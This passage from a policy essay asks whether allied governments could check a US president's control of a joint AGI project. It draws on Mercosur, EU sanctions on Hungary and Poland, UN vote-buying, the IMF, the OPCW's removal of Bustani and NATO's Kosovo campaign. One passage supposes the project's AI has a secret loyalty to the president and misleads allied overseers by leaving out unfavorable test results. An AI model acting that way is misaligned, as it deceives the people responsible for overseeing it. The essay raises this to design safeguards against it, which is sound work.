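The neighbours had their own reasons to intervene. They had only recently escaped dictatorship, and one former official told Stromberg that they feared authoritarian rule would spread. In June 1996 the Mercosur presidents signed a declaration that made democratic institutions a condition of cooperation. Díaz Barrado, Manero Salvador and Quispe Remón reprint it in *Declaración Presidencial sobre Compromiso Democrático en el MERCOSUR, 1996*. A 1998 protocol let members suspend a country where democracy had broken down.

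Mercosur's other members suspended Paraguay in 2012, after its congress removed President Fernando Lugo in a trial that took about a day. During the suspension, they admitted Venezuela, which Paraguay's senate had been blocking. Lugo's successor, Federico Franco, said that the only coup was Mercosur's own, according to MercoPress. The other governments may have been sincere about Lugo, but the suspension also let them admit Venezuela, which they wanted. If an AGI treaty let allies suspend the United States' votes during a constitutional crisis, a president would accuse them of using the suspension for their own ends, and the accusation might be correct.

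### Poland, Hungary and the EU's money

The European Union has stronger formal powers over its members than Mercosur does. Under Article 7 of its main treaty, it can suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of values such as democracy and the rule of law. All the other members must first agree that the breach exists.

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the EU to suspend a member state's voting rights, but any other member state can block the suspension. The European Commission started this procedure against Poland in 2017 because its government was bringing the courts under political control. The European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, so neither lost its vote.

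The EU then began withholding money, which did not require unanimity. It suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's regional funding in December 2022 and held back much more, including Polish and Hungarian money from its pandemic recovery fund. Hungary passed some judicial reforms in response. But Hungary could also bargain with its own veto. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion on the eve of a summit where Hungary was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine.

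Voters removed the government in both countries. Poland's opposition won in October 2023, and within months the Commission unblocked up to €137 billion and closed the Article 7 case. Hungary's government lost the April 2026 election, in which eight in ten Hungarians voted, according to The Brussels Times' *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (2026). The new government took steps against corruption and moved to join the EU's prosecution service.

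The EU soon lifted its anti-corruption curbs on funding for Hungary, freeing €4.2 billion in October (Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026)). On 20 November the Commission partially approved a further €10 billion from the recovery fund (Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026)).

The frozen funds probably helped the opposition, which in both countries promised to get them released, but it is hard to say how much because voters had many other complaints. Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for nearly eight years after the Article 7 case began. The EU's pressure worked slowly and through elections that the government could still lose. A president who used AI to control elections would have removed the means by which such pressure works.

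### Do international bodies protect democracy?

*Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), by the political scientists Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik, is the best-known general case for outside constraints. It argues that giving an international body a say in a country's affairs need not make the country less democratic, because constitutional democracy involves more than letting the current majority decide. A trade agreement can stop a small industry from getting protection at everyone else's expense. A human rights court can defend a minority that its own parliament ignores. International bodies can also bring better information and outside arguments into a national debate.

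If they are right, an allied veto over some uses of AGI could work much like a constitutional right. It would protect the people's ability to choose later by taking certain choices away from whoever held power.

Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi objected in 2011 that international bodies are political too, and that special interests can influence them as they do national governments. In an AGI project, the biggest contractor would have a strong incentive to lobby the allies.

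Jon Pevehouse's *Democracy from Above* (2005) finds that membership of regional organisations is associated with both democratisation and the survival of democracy. It combines statistics with six case studies, including Paraguay, Guatemala and Hungary. In Pevehouse's account, much of this depends on domestic politicians, who use membership to change what business leaders and soldiers stand to gain or lose. A general considering a coup, for example, must worry about the country's trade.

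A young democracy may survive because it has become secure or because it has been lucky so far. *How International Organizations Support Democratization* (Poast and Urpelainen, 2015) separates these two explanations, which earlier work had not distinguished. Nobody can directly observe which is true, so the paper uses a statistical model to estimate, for each country and year, the chance that democracy has become secure and the chance that an insecure democracy collapses. The analysis covers new democracies between 1965 and 2001 and corrects for the fact that countries choose which organisations to join.

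Joining international organisations seemed to help democracies become secure. Raising the number of new memberships by a tenth, from 25 to about 27, raised the estimated chance of becoming secure by 10% in countries without a history of military rule and by 28% in countries with one. These are relative changes, so a 50% chance would become 55% or 64%. The effect is surprisingly large for two memberships, given that many of the organisations deal with things like commodities or technical standards, so its direction is easier to believe than its size.

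Poast and Urpelainen found that membership in international organisations did not reliably prevent the collapse of an insecure democracy. Extra memberships appeared to make collapse less likely, make it more likely or have no effect, depending on which other factors the model included. They had expected no protective effect, because few international organisations can use force against a coup.

This is discouraging for allied oversight, whose purpose is to stop a seizure of power already under way. But the study leaves out long-established democracies such as the United States, and none of the organisations it covers controlled anything like the key to a country's most powerful technology.

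Meyerrose's *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In* studies 81 countries that were already democracies at the end of the Cold War, which makes it more relevant to the United States. It uses data on 76 organisations to measure how much authority these countries had given to powerful international organisations. Elected leaders were more likely to erode democratic institutions in countries that had delegated more authority, and executives in those countries became stronger relative to other institutions.

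Her explanation is that presidents and prime ministers represent their countries abroad. When decisions move to an international body, the executive takes part in making them, and legislatures and parties have less to decide. Delegation may not be the whole cause, since countries that joined powerful organisations could differ in other ways. But the mechanism is plausible and applies well to AGI. In MacAskill's proposed project, the president would presumably direct how the United States cast its 52% of the votes. He could then tell Congress that the project had decided and that changing course would break a treaty.

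The treaty could reduce this danger by giving Congress its own representatives in the project, with the same access to information as the president's. Allies would then add to what Congress knew, instead of giving the president another forum in which to act without Congress.

### Would the same conditions hold for the United States?

The four cases suggest that a guarantor does better if it is stronger or richer than the state it guards, if it has partners inside the country, and if its target cannot dismiss it.

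| Case | Stronger or richer than its target? | Main domestic partners | Could the target dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genoa's podestà | No, but able to tip the balance | The clan under attack | Not one clan alone |
| Guatemala's commission | It had foreign money but no force | Attorney general, courts, protesters | Yes, by not renewing its mandate |
| Paraguay's neighbours | Yes | Navy, air force, parliament, protesters | No |
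| The EU in Poland and Hungary | Yes | Opposition parties and voters | Only by leaving the EU |
| Allies and American AGI | No | Congress, courts, states, press | Probably |

The United States fails the condition on strength. The two sums that the EU moved to release to Hungary this autumn total about €14 billion, or roughly 7% of Hungary's annual GDP. The same share of US GDP would be about $2 trillion. No ally or group of allies pays the United States close to that much, so they have no comparable payment to withhold.

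Genoa looks like an exception, since the podestà was weaker than either clan. His 30 soldiers mattered because the two sides were evenly matched. Allies could have a similar effect if Americans were evenly divided, for example if Congress and the president each claimed to be acting lawfully and the army had not decided whom to obey. Evidence from allied inspectors, or an allied refusal to unlock a model, might then be enough to decide which side prevailed.

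But AI could destroy the balance between the clans. If one clan in the example acquired 1,000 robot soldiers, the podestà's 30 men would make no difference. The Genoese exception therefore gives allies a useful role early in a power grab, while the president still needs people who might side with Congress. The podestà also lived in the city with his own armed men, whereas allied inspectors would have no soldiers in Virginia. They would therefore need control over something the president could not easily replace, such as part of an encryption key.

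The condition that the United States meets best is having domestic partners. It has far more institutions able to act on a warning than Paraguay did in 1996, when the American ambassador reportedly had to tell members of parliament to occupy their own building. But foreign support can discredit the people it is meant to help. Morales turned an investigation of his family into a dispute about sovereignty, and an American president could describe judges who relied on British evidence as agents of a foreign power. This would be harder to do if Congress had invited the inspectors and they reported to both parties.

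Congress could also make the guarantor harder to dismiss. Presidents claim the power to leave treaties without Congress's approval, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. But in 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law could protect an AGI treaty. A president might still lock the inspectors out of the data centres, as Morales tried to shut out the commission, but he would have to break the law openly while the courts could still order him to let them back in.

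## Capture and co-optation of foreign overseers

A president has little reason to lock out allied inspectors who already do what he wants. An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of the party it should be overseeing. This can happen through co-optation, which means winning the overseer over with a share of the benefits, status or access, or through intimidation, which relies on threats. An overseer may also depend on the other party so much that it is captured without any offer or threat.

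Suppose a president wants to give the federal police a new AI model, and Canada's representative on the AGI project's board has doubts. The project could co-opt the representative by offering Canadian hospitals early access to a medical model and the representative a place on a small committee that sees everything first. The president could also intimidate Canada by threatening tariffs on its cars. Neither might be necessary if Canada's banks already ran on the project's AI and the representative knew who could switch it off. The influence of this dependence would be the hardest to prove, because nobody would have made an offer or a threat. After a few years the representative might stop having doubts and start defending Washington's view in Ottawa, and by then the project would have captured its overseer.

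The draft treaty that MacAskill wrote for Forethought gives allies a lot to lose. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and could buy the most advanced chips. But the treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include who gets chips first or who gets early access to a model, so the United States could presumably decide both with its 52% of the votes. A president could make an ally that objected wait longest for both without breaking the treaty. He could also threaten to withdraw benefits outside the treaty, such as the ally's defence guarantee.

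### What a seat on the Security Council is worth

The best evidence on buying votes comes from the UN Security Council. It has five permanent members with vetoes and ten rotating members that serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. A resolution needs nine votes, so the United States often wants the support of countries it would otherwise give little attention.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid each developing country received while on the council with what it received in other years. This removes lasting differences between countries, and they also adjusted for year-to-year changes in worldwide aid. American aid rose by 59% when a country joined, or about $16 million a year for a typical member. UN aid rose by 8%, or about $1 million, which could be due to chance.

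Kuziemko and Werker tested whether a seat attracts aid just by drawing attention to a poor country's needs. They sorted the years into three groups by how often the New York Times mentioned the council. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they can't arrange to be members during a crisis. In the years with the fewest mentions, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the years with the most, their American aid rose by almost 170%, or about $45 million, and their UN aid by 53%. American aid also fell back to roughly its old level soon after they left the council, although their needs had presumably not changed. Most of the UN increase seems to have come through UNICEF, the children's fund, which Americans had always led.

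This is good evidence that Washington paid council members, but it doesn't show that the money changed any votes because, as Kuziemko and Werker point out, nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) comes closer by examining votes on 2,530 council decisions between 1946 and 2015. Rotating members that voted with the United States on every decision in a given year received about 42% more American aid, and about 51% more in loans from both the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Members that disagreed even once got no significant increase. Some of the members that always voted with Washington may have agreed with it anyway, but any government could see from this pattern that disagreeing once might cost it money.

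After Yemen failed to support the use of force against Iraq in 1990, the United States cut all $70 million of its aid to Yemen, and the country got no IMF programme for six years.

Dreher and colleagues also found that the United States rewarded friendly countries openly through its own aid budget, but rewarded less friendly ones through the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. An AGI project would give a president another discreet way to reward countries. To keep Congress from asking why an ally had changed its position, he could have the project's managers move that ally up the queue for chips.

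All this evidence is about poor countries, whereas the allies in MacAskill's plan are rich. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) found that 34% of rotating members of the UN Security Council were in IMF programmes, against 28% of other countries, but the effect held only for low- and middle-income countries. Japan and Germany never took such loans for serving on the council, yet they usually voted with the United States. Perhaps rich countries are too expensive to buy with aid, but AGI would give Washington more to offer them. Or perhaps Washington doesn't have to pay them, because they agree with it or already depend on it for other things.

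Offers can also fail. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States reportedly promised rotating members of the UN Security Council rich rewards for supporting a resolution to authorise the war, but the resolution never came to a vote. That dispute was very public, however, and a disagreement over a secret AI model would be easier to settle with a quiet payment.

### Who decides in a crisis

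The United States has great influence over the IMF with only about 17% of the votes. The political scientist Randall Stone explains how in *Controlling institutions*. He argues that formal rules apply in ordinary times, but informal power lets leading states take control when the stakes are high. A country with good alternatives to an organisation can't credibly promise to follow its rules when it cares intensely about the result. The other members put up with exceptions because they want that country to stay.

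Stone also studied six financial crises between 1995 and 2001 for the IMF's own evaluation office, which gave him access to classified records. *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance* describes how the real decisions moved away from the executive board, which represents all the members. Deputy finance ministers from the G7 countries usually settled the size of a loan in a conference call, with the United States playing a central role. The board still had to approve the loan, but only after the political decision had been made.

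The board also learned too little to do its job. IMF officials didn't trust it with confidential information, and the staff had to support management's view in front of it. Borrowing countries resisted criticism. In all six cases, the staff's reports gave no warning that would have helped the board prepare.

There were good reasons for haste and secrecy in these crises, and in most of them the United States wanted much the same as the other G7 countries and the IMF's staff. But a president could also cite the need for haste and secrecy to bypass an AGI board. Eight allied representatives might keep their seats and votes while the president made all the decisions in a call with the head of the AI company and two friendly prime ministers.

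### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002 the United States had José Bustani removed as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the international inspectorate that checks that countries are keeping their promise to give up these weapons. The organisation's members had reappointed Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, by acclamation in May 2000.

The reason for his removal is disputed. Bustani said in 2013 that Washington feared his plans for inspections in Iraq would undermine its case for an invasion, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. John Bolton, the American official who told him to resign, insisted the problem was incompetence. The organisation was in financial trouble, which Bustani blamed on chronic underfunding, and could carry out only 55% of the inspections it had planned for 2002.

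The United States paid 22% of the organisation's budget. Brugger (2002) reports in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* that an official of the organisation said the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined an early American attempt to get Brazil to remove him quietly. Bustani recalled the British ambassador telling him that London had sent instructions to vote with Washington. If these accounts are right, four of the eight allies in MacAskill's plan helped the United States push out an independent inspector. They may have thought he was a bad manager, but the threat to the budget gave them another reason to support his removal.

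The two votes on Bustani show how much it matters whether abstentions count. In March the United States asked the executive council to call for his resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of the council's members. In April a special conference of all member states voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal needed two-thirds of only the votes for and against, so 48 of the 98 countries taking part were enough. If 18 of the 43 countries that abstained had voted against, he would have kept his job.

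Governments that are afraid to oppose Washington may still be willing to abstain, so an AGI treaty should treat an abstention as a refusal. The rule in MacAskill's summary does this by requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears complaints from international civil servants. In July 2003, the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set aside his dismissal, finding that he had not had a fair procedure. It awarded him his salary to May 2005 and €50,000 in damages, but he had not asked for his job back. The organisation had chosen his successor a year earlier (Gordon 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*). Someone seizing power with AGI might willingly pay that much to avoid inspection for a year.

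Governments can also threaten officials personally. In April 2025, 63 countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and all 27 EU members, backed a plan to charge ships for their carbon emissions. Before the final vote in October, the United States threatened the plan's supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions (Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*). Three cabinet members also raised the possibility of sanctions on individual officials, according to Renewable Matter's *United States Halted the Adoption of the Net Zero Framework*.

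The countries then postponed the decision for a year, as gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* reports. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers also opposed the plan, so American threats were probably not the only cause. But an official on an AGI board would have to consider that they might lose access to American banks.

### What AGI would change

AGI could make co-optation far more tempting. Suppose the project earned $1 trillion a year. An average allied founder, with just under 2% of the shares, would receive about $19 billion a year, more than a thousand times what a typical developing country gained from a Security Council seat. Early access to new medicines or weapons might be worth even more. Payments this large could sway countries that would never have changed a vote in exchange for aid.

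The allies might also take advice from the AI they were supposed to oversee. A minister deciding whether to approve a new use would want help with thousands of pages of technical evidence, and the project's model might be the best available. If it had a secret loyalty to the president, it could leave out one unfavorable test result or slightly understate a risk. Even without a secret loyalty, its advice might tend to reflect its developers' views.

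The president could also know far more about the allies than they knew about him. His AI could study each cabinet's finances, polls and private quarrels to find the minister most likely to give way and the smallest offer that minister would accept. In ordinary bargaining, neither side knows exactly what the other will accept, so the side making an offer often concedes more than it needs to. A president with much better AI might rarely do so.

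However, a president who had seized power would have little reason to keep paying the allies. An allied leader who understood this would refuse a promise of future profits, or at least demand payment in advance.

### The price of removing a block

Under MacAskill's six-of-nine rule, four allies can block a major decision, so the president has to win over five allies if all eight intend to refuse, but just one if only four do.

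Suppose all eight allies intend to refuse and each would change its vote for $10 billion. If the votes are public, the president can buy five for $50 billion and check that they vote as agreed. He might pay much less by playing the allies off against each other. An ally that expected five others to accept would know that refusing could not stop the decision and would only cost it the money.

If the votes are secret, an ally can take the money and refuse anyway. Suppose each ally that accepts payment has a 70% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, and that all unpaid allies refuse.

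| Allies paid | Cost | Chance of removing the block |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | $50 billion | 17% |
| 6 | $60 billion | 42% |
| 7 | $70 billion | 65% |
| 8 | $80 billion | 81% |

Even paying all eight leaves about a one-in-five chance of failure. The president could instead promise each ally $10 billion if the decision passes, however that ally votes. He would have to pay all eight, which would cost $80 billion instead of $50 billion, but he would not need to see the ballots. He would also find it harder to play the allies off against each other, because he couldn't tell which of them had agreed to a deal.

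Secret voting does less against threats. The president could warn all eight that they would lose their chips if the block held, and if the threat worked, he would not have to carry it out. The vote also has to stay secret from AI that is very good at hacking. The board should announce only whether the decision passed, because a count of eight refusals to none would reveal how everyone voted.

### Allies with aims of their own

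An overseer can also abuse its position without any help from the president. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002), the American ambassador to the chemical weapons organisation, accused Bustani of this on the eve of the vote. According to Mahley, Bustani wrote to every member's foreign minister on 5 April to defend his independence, and on the same day privately offered to give his deputy's job to an American chosen by Washington, in the hope of avoiding the special conference. The United States refused. This is one side's account, since Mahley was arguing for Bustani's dismissal, but it is plausible that an official about to lose his job would make such an offer.

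An allied government might bargain in the same way with its vote on AGI or with a kill switch. A hostile state or a rival company could also try to buy refusals. If each refusal cost $10 billion, buying the four needed to block a decision that every ally supported would cost $40 billion, but blocking one that three allies already opposed would cost only $10 billion.

Allies might also take sides in American politics. A British government that disliked the president might leak a half-finished inspection report two weeks before an election, while another government that liked the president might hold back a damaging report until afterward. Each might believe it was protecting American democracy. The treaty could make this harder by fixing publication dates in advance and requiring that every report go to the leaders of both parties in Congress at the same time. It could also require allies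 to give written reasons for a refusal, chosen from a short list of permitted grounds such as loyalty to one person or use against political opponents.

### Would the remedies work?

Having several overseers helps most if their interests and fears differ. The eight allies in MacAskill's plan are less varied than they look, because nearly all of them rely on the United States for defence. The seven countries that voted to keep Bustani were Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia. The United States would never let most of these inspect its AI, but the votes of Brazil and Mexico suggest that some democracies that aren't close allies are willing to vote against it. Brazil did have a special reason to support Bustani, who is Brazilian. Adding one or two such democracies to the board would probably do more for its independence than adding another close ally.

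The treaty could also guarantee the allies' benefits. It could divide profits and chips by a fixed formula that only a supermajority could change, and let each ally keep a working copy of an older model on its own soil. A president could then no longer use the project to punish an ally's refusal. He could still impose tariffs or withdraw troops, but the guarantee would remove the threats he could carry out most quietly. The treaty would need an exception for an ally that broke it, and an independent panel should decide when the exception applied.

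Fixed terms protect individual inspectors. The Administrative Tribunal reasoned that a limited term helps keep the head of an international organisation independent, and that a power to dismiss him at will would expose officials to political pressure. For AGI inspectors, a single long, non-renewable term would be best, together with a ban on working for the project or its contractors afterwards. Genoa imposed similar rules on its podestà. But fixed terms do little to stop anyone from buying a government's vote. Rotating members of the Security Council received extra aid even though they serve fixed terms.

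Reporting to parliaments would make a secret bargain riskier. Opposition politicians have a strong motive to ask why their government dropped an objection just before it received a shipment of chips. Stone concludes from the experience of central banks and similar bodies that publicity is the best protection for an institution's autonomy.

This remedy conflicts with secret voting, since a parliament can't judge a vote it doesn't know about. One compromise would be to publish every benefit each ally receives, but show the votes only to a small committee from all the main parties, then make them public after several years. Even with this compromise, a parliament might welcome the chips and stop asking questions.

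Independent technical staff would make it harder to mislead the allies. The IMF's experience suggests that the staff should report directly to the whole board, not through the project's managers. They should also have their own budget, computers and AI models from outside the project.

Governments will try to influence overseers. In March 2002, three days before the first vote on Bustani, the American ambassador met Bustani's American staff to discuss the campaign against him, according to an informal record, *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members*. An AGI inspectorate could reduce this risk by having people from at least three countries sign each report and letting any of them send a dissent straight to the board.

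## Veto players and gridlock

Even honest, independent allies could do harm with a veto by blocking a rule that would have restrained a president or delaying an urgent decision. The effect of a veto depends mostly on what happens when the parties can't agree and on who has to seek agreement.

George Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. For American laws these are the House, the Senate and the president, although a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override a presidential veto. An AGI treaty could add one or more allies as veto players. Policy can change only to something that every veto player prefers to the status quo, and Tsebelis calls the set of such policies the winset. If the winset is empty, nothing changes, and if it is small, big changes are impossible.

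Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, the set of changes that all veto players would accept, because any change that satisfies both the old players and the new one must already have satisfied the old ones. A new player whose views are far from everyone else's usually rules out more changes. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) finds a similar idea in James Madison, who thought that two legislative chambers were less likely to join in a sinister scheme the more they differed. The hope behind giving foreigners a veto is likewise that they would be less likely to go along with such a scheme.

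### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, limits on the government's use of AGI range from 0 (no limits) to 10 (full limits). The president's ideal is 1, Congress's is 5 and an ally's is 7. Each wants the limits as close as possible to its own ideal and will accept any change that doesn't move them further from it.

| Limits now | President accepts | Congress accepts | Ally accepts | Possible without the ally's veto | Possible with it |
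|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 | 4 to 6 | 6 only |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 2 only | 2 only |

If the limits start at 6, the president and Congress could agree to loosen them as far as 4. The ally would refuse any loosening, so its veto keeps them at 6. If the limits start at 2, the president already blocks any tightening. The ally wants tighter limits more than anyone, but a veto only lets it block changes, so its veto has no effect in this case.

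A veto protects whatever the default is, so giving allies a veto would do the most good while strict limits are in force and very little after a president has removed those limits.

The default can also get worse without a vote. Suppose a treaty bars the police from using one particular model, and a much better model comes out the next year. The treaty's wording hasn't changed, but the real limits may have dropped from 6 to 2, and the president can veto any attempt to restore them. A treaty should therefore define its limits by what a model can do, and should forbid the uses it lists for any new model until the members approve them.

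An allied veto helps to keep strict limits in place only if the ally wants stricter limits than Congress does. An ally at 3 would add nothing in either row of the table, because it would accept every change that the president and Congress could agree on. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this absorption, which happens when a veto player's views lie between those of the others. An ally could plausibly want stricter limits than Congress does on military uses that could threaten it, but this is less plausible for limits on how a president treats his critics.

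An ally at 7 becomes much more valuable if Congress moves towards the president. Suppose the president's supporters win an election and Congress's ideal falls to 2. Congress and the president could then agree to cut the limits from 6 to 0, and only the ally could block the cut. Under MacAskill's proposed rule, the president would need five of his eight allies to agree, so the fifth most lenient ally would determine whether the cut passed.

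The scale leaves out bargaining over other issues. An ally at 7 might accept limits of 5 if the president added a large shipment of chips. The more issues he can bargain over, the more easily he can find a package that everyone will accept, which is another reason to fix the allies' benefits in advance.

### When the president moves first

In the example, nothing changes until everyone agrees, but a president can often act first and leave it to others to reverse him. *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) argues that this ability to act alone, through executive orders and similar instruments, most distinguishes the modern presidency. If the other branches can't agree on a response, the president's action stands.

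Their model fits onto the same scale. Suppose the limits are at 6 and the president can change them by order. Congress can pass a bill to overturn the order, but it needs a two-thirds majority to override his veto. Suppose the member whose vote would complete that majority prefers 3. If the president moves the limits to 3, that member won't vote to change them, so the order survives. If he moves them to 1, the same member would join a majority to raise them to almost 5. The president therefore stops at 3. If he had needed Congress's agreement first, he could not have moved the limits below 4.

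Suppose that a treaty also requires an ally's agreement to overturn the order. An ally at 7 would agree, so nothing changes. But an ally at 2, perhaps one that wants to keep its cheap access to AI, would block any return to stricter limits, so the president could safely loosen them to 2.

When the executive acts first and others must agree to reverse its action, adding veto players either leaves the executive's freedom unchanged or increases it. Each new player can only reduce the number of changes that everyone accepts, and in this case those changes are ways of stopping the president.

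If all eight allies must agree to reverse a decision by the president, and each independently has a 10% chance of siding with him, there is a 57% chance that at least one will block the reversal. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the president would not need an ally's support, because the American votes alone could block a reversal.

Moe and Howell give several reasons why Congress rarely reverses a president, even one who has no foreign help. A bill has to get through committees and floor votes in both chambers, and the president needs to stop it at only one of these points. Members also tend to judge an order by how it affects their own voters rather than the power of Congress. Congress has overridden only about 7% of presidential vetoes.

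Political scientists disagree about how freely a president can act alone. Howell, in *Power without Persuasion*, argues that presidents regularly set policy over loud objections from Congress. In the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone*, Jon Rogowski finds that presidents often act alone, especially under divided government. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner find there that major unilateral actions are rare, because presidents worry that opposition in Congress or the courts will turn the public against them. If Christenson and Kriner are right, allies might restrain a president more by objecting publicly than by having a formal vote. But this restraint would weaken if a president used AI to hide his actions or to shape what the public heard about them.

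### Prior consent and permissions that expire

Policies that need new funds are an important exception to the president's advantage. Moe and Howell point out that for these he has to persuade Congress to act, not just stop it from acting. An AGI treaty could put him in the same position by requiring him to ask permission before he acts, or by making his permission expire.

Prior consent suits decisions that happen at a definite moment and are hard to undo:

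- what a model may be trained to value, before training begins
- moving a model's weights to the armed forces or any other new holder
- connecting a model for the first time to weapons, police databases or domestic surveillance
- loosening the limits on training outside the project, or amending the treaty

Asking allies to approve these decisions afterwards would be almost useless. Once a model with a secret loyalty is running the army's robots, or someone has copied the weights, a vote to reverse the decision may have no effect.

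Expiry suits long-running uses whose dangers may appear only gradually. The treaty could let a government agency use a model for six months, after which the permission would lapse unless Congress and at least five of the eight allies renewed it. The same rule could cover the list of officials with access to unreleased models. A president who had slowly turned an approved system against his opponents would then have to win a vote to keep using it, and his opponents would not need a vote of their own to end its use. Expiry would also give allies that had granted blanket consent another chance to refuse.

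Inspectors' access needs the opposite default, so that a president can't end it by refusing to renew it, as Guatemala's did.

Moe and Howell note that presidents often get money for unpopular projects by slipping them into huge spending bills. A president could get around expiry in the same way, by bundling the renewal of a police surveillance system with the renewal of AI in hospitals, so that the allies could block the first only by shutting down both. The treaty should require a separate vote on each sensitive use.

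A renewal rule that requires unanimity also lets any member demand concessions in exchange for its vote. For years, the European Union's economic sanctions on Russia expired every six months unless all the members renewed them, and Hungary used the deadlines to bargain. In December 2025 the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets indefinitely, by a qualified majority, so that no single government could release them by refusing to renew. Requiring the agreement of five allies out of eight avoids the worst of this, because no ally could end a useful programme alone.

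An expiry date would also have to stop the computers themselves, because a president could ignore a purely legal one.

### What allied approval cost in Kosovo

NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999 is a rare case in which allies had a say over individual American military actions. NATO wanted to stop Serbian forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Its 19 members made decisions unanimously, and political leaders approved many targets one at a time.

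In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Michael Short, the US general who ran the air campaign over Kosovo, recalls that the leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved individual fixed targets, such as buildings. He could decide for himself whether to attack tanks and other moving targets. *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, instead describes representatives of all 19 NATO countries voting on everything, including targets. Short's account is probably more reliable because he was closer to the decisions.

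NATO had planned for about two days of strikes, but the campaign lasted 78. Crews flew an average of only 48 strike sorties a day in the first week, according to the magazine, and the operation grew gradually to more than 600 sorties a day. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth 2001), a study for the US Air Force, finds that NATO needed three nights to get through its first 51 approved targets. It had no smooth procedure for finding and reviewing new targets until late April, about a month after the bombing began.

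*Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, identifies seven ways the campaign departed from US military doctrine, largely to keep the alliance together. For example, commanders could not strike many targets at once because approvals arrived sporadically. Many American participants believed these departures lengthened the war, increased the damage to Yugoslavia and put allied forces at greater risk.

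This evidence probably overstates how much the need for allied consent hindered the campaign. Many of the complaints came from officers who had wanted to bomb harder from the start, and nobody knows how long the war would have lasted if they had been free to do so. Lambeth also blames bad weather, hesitant leaders in Washington and a feud between American commanders. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, wanted to attack Serbian troops in Kosovo, while Short wanted to concentrate on targets around Belgrade.

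Consent also had benefits. NATO achieved its aims without losing anyone in combat, and GAO suggests that the compromises that frustrated the officers may have kept the alliance united. RAND's *Operation Allied Force* concludes that alliance politics both slowed the operation and made it possible.

By the end of the war, NATO had compromised by letting commanders approve fixed military targets themselves if they expected little harm to civilians. An AGI project could similarly let officials approve low-risk uses on their own and have allies vote only on the dangerous ones.

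The most worrying precedent for AGI is that the United States kept some of its best weapons outside NATO's system. US European Command assigned missions to B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and to cruise missiles, and the allies did not get the details. American aircraft sometimes appeared on NATO's radar displays without warning. The US had good reasons to protect its stealth technology, but a president could give similar reasons for keeping the most capable AI out of an allied project.

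### How fast AI decisions may have to be

Unanimity can also slow down ordinary laws. EU governments used to pass most laws unanimously, by informal agreement. In 1987 the Single European Act brought in qualified majority voting, and Tsebelis notes that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the EU completed its single market within five years. The new rule probably wasn't the only cause, since the governments adopted it because they already wanted a single market.

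Decisions about AI might have to be much faster. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill describes a scenario in which American leaders take seriously the possibility that algorithms will become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At a steady rate, efficiency would nearly double in three weeks, about as long as Churchill took to send his first short reply about using the atomic bomb. It would increase about twelvefold over the 78 days of the Kosovo campaign. Allies who voted within three days would delay an efficiency gain of only about 10%.

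This scenario is extreme, but it shows why a treaty needs deadlines and allied governments need technical staff on call. If an ally misses a deadline, its silence should count as refusal for the short list of dangerous decisions and as consent for routine ones.

Some critics of vetoes worry that the delays would let a rival catch up. Suppose the project is six months ahead of China, its board makes six major decisions a year, and all work stops while it decides. If each decision takes two weeks, the project loses 12 weeks a year, and its lead disappears in a little over two years. If each takes three days, the lead lasts about ten years. The actual delay should be smaller, because engineers can usually keep working while a board debates how to use a finished model.

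Speed is not always good. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would leave too little time and openness for adequate political oversight. A president could use a warning that a rival was catching up as an excuse to avoid oversight, even if the warning were true.

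### Safety measures, and ways around a veto

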